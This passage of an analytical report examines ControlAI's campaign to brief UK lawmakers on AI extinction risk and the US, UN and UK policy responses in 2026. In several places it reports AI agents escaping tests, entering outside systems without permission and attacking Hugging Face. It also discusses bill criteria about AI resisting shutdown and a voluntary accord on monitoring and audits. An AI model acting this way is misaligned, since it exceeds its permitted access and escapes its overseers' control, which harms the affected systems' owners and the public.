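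Between 80 and 85 per cent of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for tasks such as drafting speeches. Few had staff with time to study it.

García Martínez raises extinction risk with politicians by showing them the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its list of signatories, rather than asserting the risk herself. She expects that a politician who heard her say "AI poses an extinction risk" would ask "How so?", and she thinks an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of the AI companies, then describes how developers train AI and why they might lose control of it. ControlAI's approach differs from that of Soares, who advises people to state their own beliefs about the danger.

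### What a signatory agrees to

The first of the statement's three short paragraphs reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". That paragraph is true whether or not AI could kill anyone, so a politician who doubts the experts could still sign it.

In the second paragraph, the campaign speaks in its own voice and doesn't mention extinction. It praises specialised AI for boosting growth, science and public services, then warns that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". The word "would" makes this a firm prediction, but it is about security, so a politician could agree with it while thinking only of cyberattacks.

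The statement ends with a call for Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise before it took office in 2024, so a Labour MP could sign without contradicting the party, and a Conservative could sign to point out that Labour hadn't delivered. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, but the statement doesn't include that demand.

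Politicians who sign are willing to put their name to a statement that mentions extinction, but they may not expect extinction or be willing to vote for a prohibition.

### The results to May 2026

By mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed the statement. By 5 May 2026, it had 125 signatories, according to an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ninety-three sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They came from several parties and included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

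ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who hadn't previously supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings were with such politicians, that rate would give only about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so must have signed without a meeting or before one began. lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

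The success rate also rose. If ControlAI counted both figures in the same way, about 24 of the first 70 politicians signed and about 54 of the next 90, an increase from a third to 60 per cent. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that later signatures were easier to get because the first supporters took the greatest risk, with no colleagues to point to. The number of supporters then grew steadily with each briefing until it reached 40 or 50, when supporters began to introduce other politicians and the campaign spread without ControlAI's help.

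This is what one would expect if many politicians were privately worried and waiting for others to speak first. But the briefers had also become better at explaining the subject. García Martínez adds that sexualised deepfakes had made AI's harms more prominent and the technology's pace had made the issue feel more immediate. Any of these could have raised the success rate.

### What persuaded politicians, and what failed

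The list of famous signatories was one of the most useful things the briefers brought. Some politicians objected that company heads were exaggerating the risk to attract investors. García Martínez answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had risked losing millions of dollars in shares by speaking out.

Politicians also wanted to know whether voters cared. A YouGov poll for ControlAI found that 87 per cent of people in Britain wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release, and most politicians received the poll well. They often asked to keep the newspaper articles the briefers had brought.

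Comparisons with other industries helped too. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load before it opens, and the briefers asked why AI should be different. The risk was that the comparison would sidetrack the meeting into a discussion of bridges. Short phrases such as "AI is grown, not built" were useful because politicians could repeat them when constituents asked why they had signed.

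Some politicians found the danger hard to believe because the AI they knew was unimpressive. One staff member said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Others trusted company boards to stop anything dangerous, or thought a country unable to keep suicide videos off the internet had no hope of controlling superintelligence. Technical terms confused people, and some assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to deceive anyone.

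One politician interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since raised practical steps earlier in her meetings. Her experience fits the finding that fear appeals work better when they show that a remedy is effective, but she is describing her impressions and didn't compare briefings with and without a remedy.

She noticed little difference between parties. A politician's background mattered more, such as training in computer science or an interest in environmental problems that also require countries to cooperate.

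### What officials worry about without a briefing

Surveys can show what policymakers think before a campaigner reaches them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Between 2025 and 2050, 83 per cent expected AI to lead to more surveillance, 69 per cent to more misinformation and 59 per cent to more political polarisation. These local officials' worries are closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms than to a machine takeover.

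Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the two surveys, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, but the extinction statement didn't appear until 30 May 2023, when the second survey was already under way. So the statement probably didn't cause most of the rise, and officials evidently didn't need to hear about extinction to support regulation.

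Only 30 per cent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52 per cent did not. If British politicians also feel underinformed, a clear 45-minute explanation might win their support for regulation whether or not it mentioned extinction.

### Would milder words have worked as well?

ControlAI's statement has gathered 125 signatures, although the politicians and staff who first saw it all warned that "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." The signatures also weaken the Red Lines organisers' assumption that the word drives politicians away, though the organisers were thinking of heads of state, who have more to lose than a backbencher or a peer.

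But ControlAI has no results from a group of politicians who heard the same briefing without the word "extinction". A statement about loss of control might have attracted 80 signatures or 200.

The campaign could test this by randomly choosing which version each politician hears. With 100 politicians in each group and about half of them signing, the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, but it would often miss a smaller one. Politicians talk to one another, so some who heard the milder version would soon hear about extinction from colleagues.

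The 48.5 per cent figure also leaves out everyone who ignored the emails, and politicians who think the subject absurd are presumably less likely to attend a 45-minute briefing. The figure therefore shows how well a briefing works on people willing to attend one. Andrea (2026), a summary of the results by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, describes the outreach as covering all lawmakers. About 46 of the 650 MPs in the Commons, or 7 per cent, had signed by May 2026, which is a better estimate of how many MPs a campaign like this has persuaded.

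Signing also requires little of signatories, who don't have to vote for anything or find money for it. The September 2026 letter discussed below is a harder test, because its signatories asked for a ban.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that its recruitment of politicians was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. Both are members of Torchbearer Community, a group founded by ControlAI staff that works with ControlAI. They took their figures on the campaign from ControlAI, let it comment on a draft, and ended by recommending that donors give it more money. They disclose these ties and published their data for others to criticise.

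Two of the eight campaigns didn't recruit legislators. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors. The table shows the other six, with yearly averages calculated from lgonza's figures.

| Campaign | Politicians recruited | Period | Average per year | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, of whom 93 in Westminster | 16 months | 94, or 70 in Westminster | Signed a statement |
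| Zero Hour | 246 | About 5.5 years | 45 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 87 | Backed a referendum on the EU |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | Joined a network with broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | About 3 years | 17 | Signed open letters |
| Results UK | 375 | 40 years | 9 | Joined cross-party groups on its issues |
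| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | Signed a parliamentary motion |

ControlAI did well by this measure, especially for a campaign on an unfamiliar subject. But yearly averages favour young campaigns, because older ones have already approached most of the people likely to join. The fairest comparison for length is the People's Pledge, which recruited 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI recruited about 46 in 16 months.

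The claim about efficiency is weaker. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, or about 23 Westminster signatories per person per year. Zero Hour had one or two, or between 22 and 45 signatories per person per year. lgonza also rates the difficulty of ControlAI's request as "high" but dismisses the motion that MPs signed for the Big Ask as "essentially adding your name to a list". That description fits ControlAI's statement equally well.

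The Big Ask also illustrates that the goal is legislation rather than recruitment. The government announced a climate change bill 18 months after that campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. Friends of the Earth had far more staff, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs.

### From signatures to a bill

Supporters of the campaign soon went further than the statement. In January 2026, the House of Lords held two debates in which members raised the threat from superintelligence, one of them about an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records one peer urging the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity", prevent its development in Britain and champion a treaty against it. He made the claim himself rather than attributing it to experts.

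On 18 March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. It would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or cause severe harm to human life. The minister would also have had to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

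Members of the Lords later proposed similar powers. The government rejected them, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain can't "simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The Cabinet Office argued that blocking access in Britain wouldn't stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing a system. This is a fair objection to relying on a switch, but a country might still want one for data centres on its own territory.

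On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI campaigns about extinction risk, but the words "extinction" and "existential" don't appear in its full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

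Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft also restricts what might lead to it. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their models' skill at breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Cloud companies and others who supply large amounts of computing power would have to record who used it.

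The draft also makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research in which AI acts with "material autonomy". Under this provision, a developer could let an AI system choose the experiments for its successor and design the training method if a person approved the plans before each major stage, but not if a person approved only the finished model. This test is more practical than Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires full autonomy. However, the developer might still avoid the offence if a researcher approved every plan without reading it.

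Under the draft, people who built superintelligence could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft doesn't cover work done wholly abroad, so it would also require the government to seek an international ban.

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue a treaty. The group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The original statement, which was much less demanding, had 93 signatories in Westminster in May, so the new request attracted about three-quarters as many. Many politicians were evidently willing to do more than mention the risk.

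The timing makes it hard to credit the briefings alone. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Miotti himself stresses in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* that the letter came three days after Coxon's warning. The briefings may have given politicians a proposal to support when these events alarmed them, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would suggest.

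| Text | Danger described | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign statement, from 2024 | Extinction, according to experts; a threat to national and global security | Binding regulation | 125 signatories by May 2026 |
| Peer's speech, January 2026 | "an extinction threat to humanity" | A prohibition and a treaty | No commitment to a ban |
| Commons amendment, March 2026 | AI that compromises national security and escapes oversight | Emergency shutdown powers | Government rejected similar powers in the Lords |
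| Sobel's bill, September 2026 | Serious damage to British security | A prohibition and a treaty | Government declined to support it |
| Letter to Burnham, September 2026 | A "national and international security threat" | Support for the bill and a treaty | Government said the bill was the wrong approach |

Even ControlAI, which kept the word "extinction" in its statement after politicians and their staff warned against it, left the word out of the text it wanted courts to apply. Sobel did much the same in his public case for action, describing the campaign's supporters in July as a coalition that recognised superintelligence as "a global and national security threat". Naming extinction may therefore help recruit politicians without being useful in the law they propose.

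### The government's answer

Ministers had acknowledged the subject before the Lords debates. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said in a written answer that there was much uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". Three weeks later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used the same sentence in another answer, but neither answer included a promise of a new law.

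The promised AI bill didn't appear either. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* complained that the government had yet to introduce one after more than a year, and proposed using it to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence. Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, but Britain still had no government bill when Sobel presented his. That September, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a government bill because of the threat to human rights, but this different argument hadn't produced one either.

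Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government said a ban wasn't the "right approach" but left open narrower measures on national security. A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without government support. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November, and Mondaq expected the bill to make little progress after that.

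In October, the government proposed its own addition to the cyber security bill that Sobel had tried to amend. It would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. This is the closest the campaign has come to changing a binding rule, since the proposal would move the bill in roughly the direction that campaigners wanted. But powers to inspect are different from powers to shut down, and the summer's attacks gave ministers a separate reason to act.

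On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he warned of recursive self-improvement, set up a cabinet committee on AI and proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. He also spoke about keeping humans in control, which is ControlAI's theme. However, The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who attributes his change of mind to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, but Burnham didn't arrive until July.

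Two days after his appearance, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated domestic AI law. Measured against the five steps of policy uptake, the campaign had won attention and many public endorsements, but no binding rule against superintelligence.

One reason may be that ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers and peers, while ministers decide which government bills Parliament considers. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers are supposed to meet the industries they regulate, so these meetings don't prove that companies influenced the decision.

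### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which Andrea (2026) says resulted from ControlAI's work. The witnesses included Miotti, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and the researcher David Krueger. Their presence makes the claim plausible, but the claim rests on ControlAI's own account. A hearing is also only the first step of policy uptake. These witnesses were already worried about extinction, so their testimony doesn't show what Canadian lawmakers concluded.

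In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee. Most of those meetings were with staff, who can advise a member of Congress but can't endorse a ban on the member's behalf. ControlAI has since given a draft bill to offices in both parties.

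## What did governments do after the warnings of September 2026?

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic publicly gave the same warning that ControlAI had given politicians in individual meetings. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and, in several cases, entered outside systems without permission, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

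### From a resignation to a recess

Around 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Common Dreams, the post had 153 million views within 36 hours. A few hours after Coxon's post, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

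Hubinger named an object, a harm and a likelihood, but proposed no remedy. Dario Amodei proposed one in his 12 September essay on pacing, but described the danger as loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. The bluntest warnings and the most detailed proposal therefore came from the same company but in different texts, so politicians could respond to one and ignore the other.

President Trump rejected both. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He repeatedly called the warnings a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

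Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the opposite view. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set up safeguards. Developers who broke the ban could go to prison for 20 years, and the government could force their companies to close. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 3 September, several days before Coxon's post, so his warning can't have prompted it.

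The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to access secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). An inspector could test for these more easily than for an ability to outperform all humans. But the ban's scope depends on how many of the criteria a system must meet. If one is enough, the ban would already cover the AI tools that speed up research at Anthropic. If all are required, a developer could legally build a system that accelerates AI research and breaks into secured systems, as long as it still shuts down when told to.

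Other members of Congress had milder proposals. During the summer, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent evaluations and reports of serious incidents. Three senators, including the Republican majority leader, John Thune, were working on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe models.

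None of these bills became law before the midterm elections on 3 November. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump opposed regulation. A day after that article, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the window to legislate before the elections as "essentially shut". The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, sent members home to campaign, although more than 100 Democrats had asked him to cancel the recess and work on AI. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the Senate talks had also stalled by 29 September.

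### What leaders said at the UN

The UN General Assembly opened its annual meeting of world leaders two weeks after Coxon resigned. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, describes the main events. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, António Guterres used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing", similar to the phrase AI company employees had used in July. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

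On 23 September, Sam Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

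The week before the leaders met, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives" and of irreversible change for future generations. The irreversibility fits Bostrom's definition, but "every aspect of our lives" could refer to lost privacy as easily as to extinction. Türk called for international action based on human rights law.

China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI but gave them different names. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The two governments can report an escaped AI agent to each other under either name, but a shared name would matter more in a treaty, where each side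 would need to know which systems it had promised to limit.

### The renaming order

Trump had begun to promote the name "Super Intelligence" in his UN speech, where he said that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. On 29 September he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies don't have to change older documents.

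The order's stated reason for adopting "super intelligence" is that the term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The order mentions "limitless opportunities" and no dangers. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reproduces the text, presents the change as an attempt to improve AI's image during a backlash over electricity prices and jobs. The new name may not help much, since 53 per cent of people preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent "super intelligence" in a poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

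The federal definition of artificial intelligence hasn't changed, and for now the government uses "super intelligence" to mean the same thing. 15 U.S.C. § 9401 defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" in pursuit of objectives set by people. An email spam filter fits this definition, so the government's use of "super intelligence" covers software that has existed for decades.

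The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition that reflects the capabilities of today's most advanced systems. No proposal seems to have become public by early December. Kratsios only had to submit the proposal to the president, so Trump may have received one without publishing it. Congress would still have to pass the new definition to change the statute.

Campaigners had used "superintelligence" to describe a machine that might kill everyone. Trump adopted nearly the same word as a term of praise while calling their warnings a hoax. "Super intelligence" appears throughout federal documents after September, so a researcher who measured the warnings' influence on policy by counting words might wrongly conclude that they had succeeded.

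The change could also confuse the debate about a ban. If Congress asked a federal agency to comment on the Sanders–Casar bill, the agency would have to use the same term for both the machines the bill prohibits and the chatbot that helps people find government services.

### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Accord is a single page of text followed by signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it.

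The opening clause makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies then promise four layers of control:

| Layer | What the company promises | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | The company |
| Internal team | Confirm that the controls operate as intended, and fix problems | The company |
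| External assessment | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls operate as intended | An outsider hired by the company |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Independent members of the company's board |

The risks named are "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", along with unintended hacking. The word "like" allows a company to monitor for other dangers but doesn't require it to. "Alignment" covers part of what people mean by loss of control, because a model that resists its developers is misaligned. But the four layers don't mention extinction, recursive self-improvement or the pace of development, and they don't require a company to stop training a dangerous model.

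The auditor checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A company that decides to monitor one in every hundred of its agents' tasks could pass if its software does exactly that, even though it never looks at the other 99. To find that fault, an auditor would need a standard for how much monitoring is enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common testing method and doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor.

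If OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face again, OpenAI would be breaking its promise about hacking. Its board committee would receive a report and should make sure staff fixed the problem. The Accord wouldn't require OpenAI to tell the government or the victim, and nobody could fine the company for breaking its promise. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

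In the remaining clauses, the companies agree to meet regularly to develop common standards and accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued the companies for allegedly coordinating to slow AI down. They also point out that President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments in 2023. Illinois had gone further in July 2026 by requiring independent audits by law.

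The Accord gained deadlines two months later. On 3 December, administration officials met the companies, which agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before those standards exist. They will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

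### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

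The Super Intelligence Force's stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It must report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so its report is due in February 2027. When it started work in mid-October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

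An intelligence chief now leads American AI policy, which securitisation theory would predict if the government had accepted that AI threatens survival. But Trump asked the force to keep America ahead, which is closer to racing than to imposing emergency limits on AI. The December deadlines for auditors are slight evidence of a move towards such limits.

The Justice Department set up its own task force, which concentrates on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The threats listed in the department's memorandum don't include an agent escaping on its own, as OpenAI's did.

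### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new members take their seats in January 2027. In the meantime, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write bills and investigate AI incidents for Congress.

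By early December, three serious bills or drafts on the most capable models were circulating. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Power over release | Recursive self-improvement |
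|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce secretary can block a release | Limits on the pace of progress and on automation |
| MONITOR Act, by a Democratic senator | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models | Disclosure and audits |

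The SAFE draft comes closest to what Amodei and the employees had asked for. It would let a federal testing centre set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. However, most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If a new generation of models arrived every four months, four or five generations would appear before the limits took effect.

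Supporters of a ban also gained ground. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, plans to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. He also plans to make it a crime to deploy AI that destroys civilian populations, which of these proposals comes closest to writing extinction into law. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House.

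In the first week of December, Sanders told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that experts say people can't control, and that AI should be considered a national emergency. But the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that members still hadn't agreed on which ideas belonged in a law. Some of the urgency that week came from hearings on whether Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China, an issue that has little to do with human extinction.

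### How far each response got

| Response | Highest step of uptake | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council briefing | Attention | Any commitment by the United States to international rules |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Public endorsement, by its sponsors | A majority in Congress and the president's signature |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER | Public endorsement, by their sponsors | The same |
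| Declaration by 22 countries | Official text | Binding force, and the United States |
| US–China dialogue | Official text | Limits on AI |
| White House Accord | Official text | Penalties and a common standard |
| Super Intelligence Force | Official text | A report, due in February 2027 |
| Renaming order | None, for the risk | Any mention of danger |

The renaming order binds federal agencies only in their choice of words. By early December, the warnings had produced no new federal law for regulators to enforce. California adopted laws that autumn on validating AI auditors, but its legislature had passed the bills by 31 August, before Coxon resigned.

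### Incidents, warnings, companies or the election?

The incidents best explain the wording of the Accord. Its most specific promise is that models won't hack or enter systems in unintended ways, which the companies' agents had just done. None of its clauses responds to Hubinger's estimate. The administration had also worried about hacking before September. In June, Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. According to Crowell & Moring, this seems to have been because of the models' cyber capabilities. But the order also rejected "overly burdensome regulation".

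The companies' positions help explain why the Accord was so easy to sign. Many of them already had internal safety teams, and Amodei and Altman had promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which is more than an auditor might get on an annual visit. The Accord left out Amodei's other main request, a slower pace. Meta and Nvidia might not have signed a text that included it, and Trump wouldn't have wanted it included.

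The evidence that the warnings influenced policy is stronger in Congress. Politico reported in November that Trahan was adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement to the FRONTIER Act, and that her Republican co-author hadn't accepted the changes. The draft moved towards what the speakers wanted, so their warnings may well have influenced it. But Coxon, Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter had all warned about AI that builds its successors, and only some of them said that everyone could die. Trahan could have responded to the danger of self-improvement without believing the claim about extinction. Records of which warnings her staff discussed while revising the bill would help to show whether that claim influenced it.

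The election mainly explains what Congress can attempt next. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice, but the question combined the two, so it may have counted voters who were angry about their electricity bills and had no opinion on superintelligence. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, and on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with their electricity costs.

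Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas from January without any Republican votes. Passing a law is much harder, because they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.
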